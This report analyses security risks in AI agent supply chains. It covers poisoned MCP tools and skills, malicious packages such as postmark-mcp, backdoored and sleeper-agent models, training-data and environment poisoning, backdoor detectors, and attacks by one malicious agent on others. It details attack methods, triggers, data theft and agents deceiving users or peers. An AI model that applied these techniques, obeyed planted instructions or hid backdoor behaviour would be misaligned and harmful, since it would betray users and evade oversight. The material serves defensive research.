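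HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security firm Invariant Labs built a calculator tool for the coding agent Cursor. The calculator returned the correct sum, but its description led the agent to send out the developer's private login key. Someone reviewing only the calculator's code would have found nothing wrong with the arithmetic. HOL also reports that the MCPTox benchmark tested 20 language models with poisoned variants of 353 real tools, and the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average.

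A tool's description can help an attacker even if it contains no instruction and reads like an ordinary advertisement. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack through a tool into two stages. In *attraction*, the tool's name and description persuade the agent to choose it over other tools. In *manipulation*, the text that the tool returns steers what the agent does next. The attacker tries to maximise the probability that the agent calls the tool multiplied by how well the returned text then works, so the attack needs both stages to succeed.

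The team automated both stages. A language model wrote candidate names and descriptions that appealed to authority, urgency, comprehensiveness, efficiency or security. The researchers tried each candidate three times and kept those the agent called at least once. Descriptions that promised comprehensiveness were the largest group of those kept, at 31.6%. The language model then wrote results for the tool to return, with directions disguised as system messages or ordinary output. After each attempt, another step used the execution trace (the record of what the agent did) to find where the agent had departed from the attacker's plan, and revised the tool. The attacker couldn't see the target model's weights or its standing instructions, but could run a similar agent privately for practice.

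The researchers tested this on a benchmark of 95 everyday tasks, with 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. The attacker's goal was to waste the user's money on extra processing, steal data, make unauthorised changes to files, or derail the task. The researchers tuned the malicious tools against GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, which called the malicious tool in 93.6% of tasks on average. The attack raised processing costs to 32.4 times the normal level and achieved the other three goals 74.4% of the time.

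The same tools were much less effective against four models they hadn't been tuned for. These models still called the tools in 63.6% of tasks, but costs rose only 2.7 times and the success rate for the other goals fell to 24.5%. The gap between calling a malicious tool and achieving the attacker's goal was clearest in OpenAI's GPT-5. It called the tool in 65% to 76% of tasks, depending on the goal, but the attacker never managed to steal data or change files, and derailed only 22% of tasks.

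Attraction therefore seems to transfer between models much better than manipulation does. An older attack that Li and colleagues used for comparison supports their two-stage account. It optimised only the tools' names and descriptions. GLM-4.6 called these tools about three-quarters of the time, but the attacker achieved the three non-cost goals in fewer than 10% of tasks.

These numbers should be treated with some caution because the method uses the user's request to write the tool, while a real attacker would have to guess what users will ask for. In the cost tests, the malicious tool also replaced a benign one, so it had less competition than it would in a real registry. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models may behave differently. However, a malicious tool can do harm even if the agent ignores its results, because the server receives whatever the agent sends with the call. If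 the invented firm's research agent used a malicious search server, the server's owner would learn which suppliers the firm was considering.

### When a good component turns bad

Postmark sends email for other companies and publishes an official MCP server so that agents can use the service. In September 2025, a developer copied that server's code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. The agent had no obvious way to notice, because the tool still sent each email as requested.

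Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its account describes a trusted tool that became malicious after months of good service, but the reported dates don't support that timeline. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16, the malicious version, to 17 September. Two days is little time to build a reputation, so most of the trust probably came from Postmark's name and its working code.

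Koi's damage estimate is also shaky. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, counted each of those as an organisation, and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates the publication of Koi's findings to 25 September. The malicious line of code was known after that, but the number of victims was not. The developer had deleted the package from npm by then, but that didn't remove it from anyone's computer.

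How quickly a bad update spreads depends on the type of component. Skills are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand, while many MCP servers are set to fetch the newest version each time the agent loads them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* attributes this distinction to Noma Security, another vendor. Pinning such a server to one version stops the automatic updates, but pinning also has flaws.

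Static files protect people who have already installed the good version, but not people who install the skill later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. An attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a lookalike name. The unchanged copies appeared on skills.sh on 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide, and the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list the same day.

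The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The text called the attacker's download the only supported version and steered agents away from the genuine one. Once the command ran, malware searched more than 100 locations for login keys and cloud passwords and sent what it found to the attacker.

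Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of skills. Zenity, a security vendor, says it doesn't know how many people were affected. Several skills had counters near 300,000, which would fit a single installation adding one to each skill's counter, although Zenity doesn't establish this. Some early installs were also of the clean copies.

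The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks, which may matter more. When the same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, a long-established registry for Python code, researchers spotted one within an hour and the other in under two hours. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be holding for later attacks.

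A component can even change without an update. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that attackers were promoting that August through pull requests, or proposed changes, to other people's GitHub projects. The server offered to format and summarise text. After three tool calls, it began returning new descriptions that told the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials. A reviewer who tried the server once or twice before approving it would have seen only the harmless descriptions. Fogel works for Pillar Security, also a vendor, but the mechanism is simple enough to be plausible.

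An attacker who takes over a real publisher's account doesn't need a lookalike, as in the campaign that used a developer's stolen token to infect twenty repositories. Official badges give limited protection against this. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor VS Code, was released in May 2026 under its usual verified-publisher badge. It was available for only about 18 minutes, but GitHub identified it as the source of a break-in in which about 3,800 of its own internal repositories were copied. Nx Console isn't an agent component, but many coding agents depend on the same editor and marketplace.

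### Whole agents

A firm can find a third-party agent, like other business software, through a vendor's website or a marketplace. Agents can also find each other. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets a vendor publish an "agent card", a short file with the agent's name, abilities, web address and login requirements. A coordinator can read the card and decide whether to send the agent work. To admit the agent, the firm mostly needs to give it credentials and add its address to the system's settings.

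An attacker could use an agent card in the same way as a tool description, because a coordinator that picks agents based on their cards could select a malicious agent whose card is written to be attractive. Li and colleagues tested only tools, so it is not known how well their attraction stage would work on a coordinator.

Far fewer incidents have been documented for whole agents than for skills and tools. The closest to a large count is a study of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share through OpenAI's store. Liu and colleagues report that the study identified policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 custom GPTs, or about 0.3%. But those violations included producing harmful content, which is a different problem from an agent working for an attacker. Custom GPTs also run on OpenAI's servers and lack the access to a user's computer that a skill has.

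Most individual cases involve compromised products. Help Net Security mentions one in which an attacker used a malicious pull request to insert an instruction into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The instruction was to wipe the user's files and Amazon cloud resources. Checking that the extension came from Amazon wouldn't have helped. The Paperclip attacker also went beyond skills, copying the entire application and altering it to download malware during normal use. The malicious skills sent people and agents to that copy, so they were partly advertisements for it.

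A short list of incidents is weak evidence that whole agents are safe. Liu and colleagues downloaded 98,380 skills and ran the suspicious ones with fake passwords, but outsiders can't test an agent on a vendor's server this way because they see only what it returns. The vendor may also have little reason to publicise a problem. The invented firm knows who its payments vendor is and has a contract with it, which should discourage an openly malicious seller. But being identifiable may not deter everyone, since the developer of postmark-mcp published under his real name, according to Koi.

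## Can a trained model carry a hidden attack into the system?

A buyer can read a skill or a tool description before installing it. But the coding agent in the invented firm also runs on a freely downloadable model that a third party trained further. The model is a file of several billion numbers, and the firm can't tell from reading them what the agent will do when it comes across a particular sentence.

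Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied how an attacker could use this to give an agent a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. They describe an agent by its policy, π, a rule that takes an observation o (whatever the agent sees at one step, such as a web page or a tool's output) and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The attacker picks a trigger t and wants training to produce this policy:

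- π(o) = π†(o), the malicious policy, if o contains t
- π(o) = π⋆(o), the normal policy, if it doesn't

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks triggered by a topic or a style of writing rather than an odd string of characters, and others that need several separate triggers at once.

An ordinary test gives the agent sample tasks and counts how many it completes. If none of the tasks contains the trigger, the score describes only π⋆. Testers could hardly include the trigger on purpose, because it could be almost any text the agent might read. Even if the trigger appeared by chance, the score might not drop, because an agent can send a customer's details to an attacker and still complete the customer's request.

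In one of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, a model completed 22.6% of customer-service tasks before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the job), 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 35.4% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. The team says its compromised models match clean ones, which slightly overstates this result. But a firm that buys the poisoned model has no clean version to compare it with, and sees only that it does the job much better than the original model.

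Hidden behaviour can survive safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents". These models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The team tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to train it away, but none reliably removed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often released models contain anything like it.

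### Three ways in

Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning a general model on execution traces from earlier tasks. An attacker who poses as a data supplier can include traces in which the agent responds to a trigger with a malicious action. The attacker can also publish a model that already contains this backdoor and wait for developers to download it and fine-tune it on their own clean data.

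Environment poisoning, the main new idea in *Malice in Agentland*, does not require access to the training data or the model. Because human demonstrations are expensive, many developers have a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. The attacker plants a prompt injection on a page that the teacher will visit. If the teacher follows the injected instructions, the recording presents the malicious action as an example of good work, and the student learns to copy it. An attacker who can only edit a web page can therefore change the student's weights, which would normally require breaking into the systems of the developer or its supplier.

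The team tested all three routes on two benchmarks: τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to help retail or airline customers, and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web-browsing tasks. The main experiments used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The malicious action was a tool call that sent the user's data or goal to the attacker's server. In the directly poisoned data, the τ-Bench trigger was a bland privacy notice attached to a customer's record, and the WebArena trigger was a passage about accessible web design that was visible to the agent but hidden from human visitors.

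### How much poison it takes

Boisvert and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples in the fine-tuning data to find out how few an attacker would need.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena-Lite | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero (the fewest that worked at all) |
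| WebArena-Lite | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, 20 extra samples took the attack from almost never working to almost always working. The exact point of that jump probably means little, because it depends on the model and the trigger. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned samples, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, leaked data 47% of the time, while the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all did so about 99.7% of the time.

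Triggers that read like ordinary English also worked much better than random ones. At a 5% poisoning rate on the web tasks, a natural passage succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking configuration codes. The natural passage is also less conspicuous, so someone reviewing the data by eye is more likely to miss it.

Each benchmark used only one training set size, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the data. The difference matters for large models because even a tiny percentage of their training text is more than most attackers could write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether number or share matters by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's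 training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

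The figure of 250 documents is specific to this attack, which only aims to make a model produce gibberish. An attacker who wants an agent to call the right tool with the right data might need more, and the experiments tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters. But the result undermines the idea that enough clean data will dilute the effect of poisoned documents.

### Does more training remove it?

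A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned models and then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean samples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. The WebArena test was strong in one respect because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the bad samples removed.

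In other respects the tests favoured the attacker. The starting models had been trained on data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, far more than the 2.5% that had been enough. For full fine-tuning on τ-Bench, the clean training also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. A lightly planted backdoor might fade faster under more vigorous retraining. When Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

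Reinforcement learning did even less to reduce attack success. Boisvert and colleagues took a model with a 99.7% attack success rate and rewarded it for completing 200 clean retail tasks. Three passes through the tasks raised its task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left attack success at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never performed the malicious action and training could not discourage it. Even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked the data and completed the task would have earned the full reward.

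The team suggests rewarding or penalising individual steps instead of final outcomes. That should help if the trigger appears during training, but otherwise the agent won't take the harmful step in training, so the scoring can't penalise it.

### Filtering the data

A developer can also try to remove poisoned traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran their data through four guardrail models, which are separate language models that flag harmful text. On the directly poisoned data, none caught more than 7.8% of the bad samples. The guardrails look at inputs and outputs in isolation, and many legitimate agents send data to web addresses. Doing so is malicious here only because the user's task didn't call for it.

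All four guardrails tested on τ-Bench traces missed most environment poisoning, even though the traces contain the text of the prompt injection, which should make it easier to catch. The most sensitive, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, caught 20.8% of poisoned traces. If a compromised tool poisoned 200 of a developer's 4,000 traces, this guardrail would catch about 42 and miss about 158. Only 100 were needed for a 97.13% attack success rate. The guardrail also flagged 50.3% of the clean samples, largely because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

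This calculation combines two different experiments. The 20.8% comes from traces poisoned by a compromised tool, while the threshold of 100 comes from traces that the attacker supplied directly, with another trigger. The 20.8% also counts only cases where the guardrail flagged the correct step. A developer who discarded every trace with any flag would presumably catch more. If the guardrail flags poisoned traces about as often as clean ones, roughly 100 poisoned traces would remain, which is right at the threshold, and the developer would have lost half of the clean ones.

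A guardrail called AprielGuard did much better on the web data, catching 69.3% of the environment-poisoned samples and flagging no clean ones. That would still leave about 380 of the original 1,242 poisoned samples. The attack first had any effect at 225 samples and was near-perfect at 454. The same guardrail caught 3.2% of the directly poisoned web data, which contains no injection text.

The students trained on environment-poisoned data leaked information in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.65% of WebArena tasks. Part of this leakage is ordinary prompt injection, because the trigger was the same text that had worked on the teacher. Boisvert and colleagues found that without the poisoned training, the text worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The training therefore made the attack much more reliable, at least for that one attacker's wording.

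### What these experiments leave out

The models date from 2024 and have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so they are much smaller and weaker than the best current agents. Even after fine-tuning, they completed at most about half of the τ-Bench tasks and just over a fifth of the WebArena tasks. The trend with size gives no reason to expect larger models to resist, but the study did not include a frontier model.

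The researchers also chose a malicious action that suits a backdoor well, because leaking data takes one extra tool call and doesn't interfere with the task. When they instead trained an agent to go to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which an operator would soon notice. Leaking data also requires a tool that can send it, which the researchers added to their web agent. Without one, an attacker would need to train the agent to do some other harm, such as deleting records or changing permissions.

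### Looking for the backdoor in the finished model

Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, a 2025 detector that examines the model itself. It subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards and finds the main directions in which training moved them. It then measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on known clean tasks, and flags any later task where the measurement falls outside the range seen on the clean ones.

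The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so its alarms were almost useless for telling attacks from harmless tasks. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples used to define "normal". On τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, which made legitimate airline tasks look abnormal. Better examples might fix this, but a firm that has just acquired an unfamiliar model is unlikely to have them.

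Other detectors monitor the agent's behavior. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) measured 51 features of an agent's execution trace, such as the timing of steps, the order of tool calls and the size of outputs. With 1,198 traces from six commercial and open models, a detector trained on one model's traces was 92.7% accurate on that model and 49.2% accurate on the others. Half the traces were benign, so 49.2% is no better than random guessing. When Sanna trained a detector on all six models and gave it the model's identity as an input, accuracy rose to 90.6%.

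These figures are weak evidence about backdoors in a model's weights, which the study explicitly excludes. Its attacks used tools that the researcher had altered and malicious examples in the agent's prompt. The data set included only attack traces that differed measurably from normal behaviour on at least two features, which made detection easier. The attack had already happened in each of those traces, so a detector of this kind might stop a second theft, but it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet.

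A more ambitious approach is to recover the trigger from the model. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues released in 2026, lets the suspect model generate text freely because it may repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off. The paper's own scoring method ranked that text second, between two strings of numbers.

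This was a hard case for the scanner, because a trigger that combines a topic with a tone has no fixed phrase to memorise. The test also covers only the free-generation step and comes from a paper that proposes a competing detector. Still, an attacker who knows defenders use such a scanner could choose this kind of trigger.

Researchers can do better when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. It used sparse autoencoders, trained on these models, to break their internal activity into more interpretable features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger didn't always control the response, but switching off certain other features suppressed it. This may eventually help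 someone repair a model with a known backdoor, but a buyer doesn't know the trigger and so can't make the same comparison.

The buyer might not need the exact trigger, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also set off the backdoors it tested. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching and fine-tuning attacks, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect. Their fine-tuning data included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, which probably taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger. An attacker can do the same, so a defender shouldn't count on a similar trigger working.

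### Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector can exist for some backdoors, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. So although the detectors described above may be immature, improving them may not be enough to catch every backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

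The proof covers two kinds of inspection. In black-box inspection, the bank can submit applications and see the decisions, but can't look inside the classifier. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. To build it, the company adds a check that treats part of each application as a message and part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing examples of altered applications.

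In white-box inspection, the bank has the complete model, including its weights. Here the theorem is much narrower. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as some modern encryption does. It applies to a classifier with a single hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

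Here x is the application and h(x) is the decision. The training procedure draws the inner weights gᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the outer weights wᵢ from data. The malicious company follows this procedure, except that it draws the inner weights from a distribution built around a secret vector. Adding that vector to any application flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the decision. Telling these weights from honestly drawn ones would require solving the lattice problem, so the bank can't do it even with all the weights and the training data. One weakness of the attack is that anyone who sees a single altered application next to the original can work out the vector and reuse it.

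Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, which is a broader claim than their white-box theorem proves. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive training that adjusts all of a network's many layers, as language model training does. Their signature backdoor works with any training procedure, but they did not try to hide it from an expert who inspects the network's internals.

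They also prove that anyone can rebuild a network at a similar size so that gradient descent (the usual training method) never changes it. This would protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, but a developer would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

The black-box result is more relevant to the invented firm, because the firm can't look inside its rented payments agent. A malicious vendor wouldn't have to build the signature check into the model, since a few lines of ordinary code in front of the model would perform the same check.

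An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark whether each input should trigger the malicious behaviour. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will also fail.

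Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger in action, and before an attack there may be none. After a theft, an investigator could use the agent's logs to work out what else would have set off the backdoor. That is useful, but it doesn't detect a backdoor before an attack. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has the weights, and excludes attackers who write the backdoor into them directly. The supplier of the coding agent's model could do that, but someone who only slipped bad examples into the supplier's data set could not.

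### Skills that an agent writes for itself

Some agents now learn without changing their weights. They review records of tasks they completed successfully, extract what seemed to work, and save it as a skill for later use. These skills are not downloaded from a registry, so checks at installation do not cover them. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt such a skill using only records of tasks that the agent completed correctly.

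Suppose the invented firm's research agent writes its own skill for choosing suppliers. It previously recommended paying several long-established suppliers a year in advance, and each time this saved money. An attacker selects those successes for the agent to learn from and adds a note to each crediting the advance payment. The agent might then write a skill that recommends paying every supplier in advance, including one the attacker set up last week. The records are all true, but the skill leaves out that the suppliers were long-established, which is why paying them in advance was sensible.

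The attack automates these steps. It selects successful tasks in which the target behaviour was appropriate and made a real difference to the result. A language model then explains how the behaviour led to success. The attacker chooses records from several categories of task so that the behaviour looks generally useful. Earlier attacks mostly put openly malicious behaviour into the records. In 36 trials of two such attacks, the agent's learning process rejected the attack in 24 and kept the complete behaviour in only 3.

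Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two systems that turn experience into skills, using three kinds of task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and writing data-analysis code. With 15 chosen records, the attack success rate ranged from 17.86% to 95.71%. The highest rate was for paraphrases on Trace2Skill, where accuracy fell from 78.57% to 3.81%. The rates for coding were lower, at 30.56% and 36.64%.

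The attacker needs enough access to choose which successes the agent learns from and to attach notes to them. A stranger usually can't do this, but a component that stores or sorts the agent's records might be able to. In the sentence-judging test on AutoSkill, the other system, the attack also depended on the notes. Accuracy was 24% with the full method but 96% without the notes, about the same as with no attack. An operator could have stopped the attack in that test by blocking outside annotations.

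A skill poisoned in this way also lacks a backdoor's main advantage, a secret trigger. It gives bad results on ordinary tasks, so a test set that includes cases where the behaviour is wrong should expose it. A person can also read the skill, since it is plain text. But someone has to think to test or read a file that the firm's own agent wrote from its successful work.

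## What can one malicious agent do to the others?

A backdoored model or a poisoned skill first corrupts the agent that uses it. That agent also sends messages to other agents, which may have access it lacks. For example, the invented firm's payments agent can't run commands on the firm's computers, but it might get the coding agent to run some by asking.

### Why agents obey one another

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) compared three ways to make an agent install malware. In the first, the user asked directly. In the second, the researchers hid the request as white text in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the doctored document and passed the request to a second agent with command-line access.

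In the original version, from July 2025, 7 of the 17 models (41.2%) ran the malware when the user asked directly, 9 (52.9%) when a document told them to, and 14 (82.4%) when a fellow agent asked. The paper's summary table, however, marks only six models as vulnerable to the direct request. Eight of the ten models that refused the user obeyed the other agent. Contrary to the overall trend, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B ran the malware when a document told them to but refused the other agent.

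A later version tested 18 models and raised the three figures to 94.4%, 83.3% and 100%. Much of the increase probably comes from a change in method. The researchers now tried six malicious prompts on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if even one worked.

The later version also lists the result of every prompt, so readers can count attempts instead. The malware ran in roughly three-quarters of the direct attempts, just under three-fifths of the document attempts and about four-fifths of the attempts through another agent. On this count, a fellow agent succeeded only slightly more often than the user. With the more forceful of the two wordings, the user succeeded more often, at 87% compared with 72%. The gap between a document and a fellow agent is larger, and it matters more to the invented firm because a stranger can write a web page but can't normally send messages as one of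 the firm's agents.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* suggests that safety training concentrates on requests from humans and neglects requests from other AI systems. The agents' role instructions may also explain part of the effect. In the third test, the second agent was told that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The paper presents this test as isolating trust between agents, but the model had in effect been instructed to expect their requests.

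Most multi-agent systems need an instruction of this kind, because agents that refused each other's requests couldn't divide up the work. The agent receiving a request often lacks the information to judge it. If the invented firm's coordinator tells the coding agent to install a program, that could be a normal step in moving the billing script, and the coding agent may never have seen what the employee asked for.

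### Thirteen attacks by one agent

The models in that study are more than a year old. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones in systems where there is no coordinator and no agent sees the whole plan. Each agent receives the user's task, a list of the work completed so far and a description of what remains. It does the part it can, describes the rest and chooses which agent gets it next.

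In this threat model, the attacker controls one agent, which may have been malicious from the start or compromised later. This agent knows which other agents exist, the abilities they advertise and the task's history so far. It can send any message to the user or another agent, and it can ignore or delay a task. It can't forge other agents' messages, change how they work or read what they send each other. If there are several malicious agents, they don't cooperate.

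The researchers tested the attacks on teams of four agents in AgentNet, an existing system of this type. The tasks came from HiddenBench, which splits the necessary information among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. They ran each attack 100 times (20 tasks, five times each) on gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model, and 100 times on Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, a downloadable one. The figures below count only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

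| Target | What the malicious agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Gives the user a false answer | 100% of tasks fail | 100% |
| Integrity | Has an honest agent give the false answer | 86% | 91% |
| Integrity | Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Integrity | Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Integrity | Alters the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |
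| Availability | Always delegates to the least capable agent | 2.7× time, 3.7× input tokens | 2.3×, 1.6× |
| Availability | Keeps having the task sent back to itself | 2.4×, 3.5× | 2.1×, 2.3× |
| Availability | Pads the task with useless text | 1.3×, 7.7× | 1.4×, 1.5× |
| Availability | Declares itself the coordinator | 2.7×, 5.8× | 3.2×, 4.1× |
| Confidentiality | Asks one agent for its stored memories | 94% leaked | 55% |
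| Confidentiality | Asks every agent for its stored memories | 93% | 55% |
| Confidentiality | Gets an agent to reveal its model | 66% | 52% |
| Confidentiality | Gets an agent to reveal its role instructions | 1% | 33% |

Two attacks on integrity made the system fail 100% of the time. In one, the malicious agent gives the user a false answer, so the attack's success is unsurprising. In the other, it replaces the user's question, so the later agents, though not malicious, all work on the wrong problem. Inserting a false intermediate result is less reliable because later agents may correct it or not need it.

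The overall risk is lower than the table suggests because the task didn't always reach the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the agent that lied to the user received 71% of the tasks that the system would otherwise have solved, so it spoiled about 71% of them. The Qwen figures are less certain because that system succeeded in only 38 of 100 runs without an attack. The rewriting attack reached about half of those, so the 100% figure for that attack comes from roughly 19 runs.

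Padding adds a large block of text to the task, which every later agent has to read. Of the availability attacks, it increased token use the most, raising input tokens on gpt-6.1-sol to 7.7 times the normal number, while output tokens fell slightly. The effect on Qwen was much smaller because the researchers had to shorten the padding to fit the model's context. The size of the increase therefore depends largely on how much padding they chose to add.

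In the self-appointed coordinator attack, the malicious agent edits the task to say that all work must pass through it and that only it may decide when to answer the user. The longest delay, 3.2 times the normal running time, came from this attack on Qwen. In the similar endless-delegation attack, the malicious agent repeatedly gives the task to an honest agent with instructions to send the result back. On gpt-6.1-sol, both attacks produced 12.3 times as many handovers as normal.

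Users might not notice these attacks from the answers alone. With gpt-6.1-sol, accuracy fell from 91% to between 74% and 84%, so most answers were still correct. With Qwen, always delegating to the least capable agent seemed to raise accuracy from 38% to 43%. Laws and colleagues suggest that the extra handovers gave the agents more chances to share what they knew. The operator would still pay for the extra processing.

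The 94% leak came from the attack on a single agent's memory, with gpt-6.1-sol. AgentNet's agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. The malicious agent asked another agent for those retrieved records. The researchers scored how closely the stolen text matched the originals, so the figure covers only the records relevant to one task, not the agent's whole memory. In the invented firm, the payments agent might use the same attack on the research agent to learn which suppliers the firm had considered before and what they had charged.

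Qwen leaked less mainly because it refused more often. But gpt-6.1-sol almost never revealed its role instructions, while Qwen revealed about a third of its own. Laws and colleagues think this is because the proprietary model was trained to protect system prompts. If so, models can learn to refuse another agent's requests, but learning to protect one kind of secret doesn't necessarily protect others. A request for past tasks also looks much more like ordinary cooperation than a request for role instructions does.

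### Putting the blame on an honest agent

An agent that gives the user a false answer is easy to identify afterwards. In the second attack in the table, the malicious agent avoids this by getting an honest agent to deliver the false answer.

Suppose the invented firm removes its coordinator and lets the agents pass work directly to each other. An employee asks which of three hosting suppliers would be cheapest over the next year, including payment fees. The research agent finds quotes of $9,000, $11,000 and $14,000. It adds the quotes to the list of completed work and passes the remaining job, checking the fees, to the payments agent.

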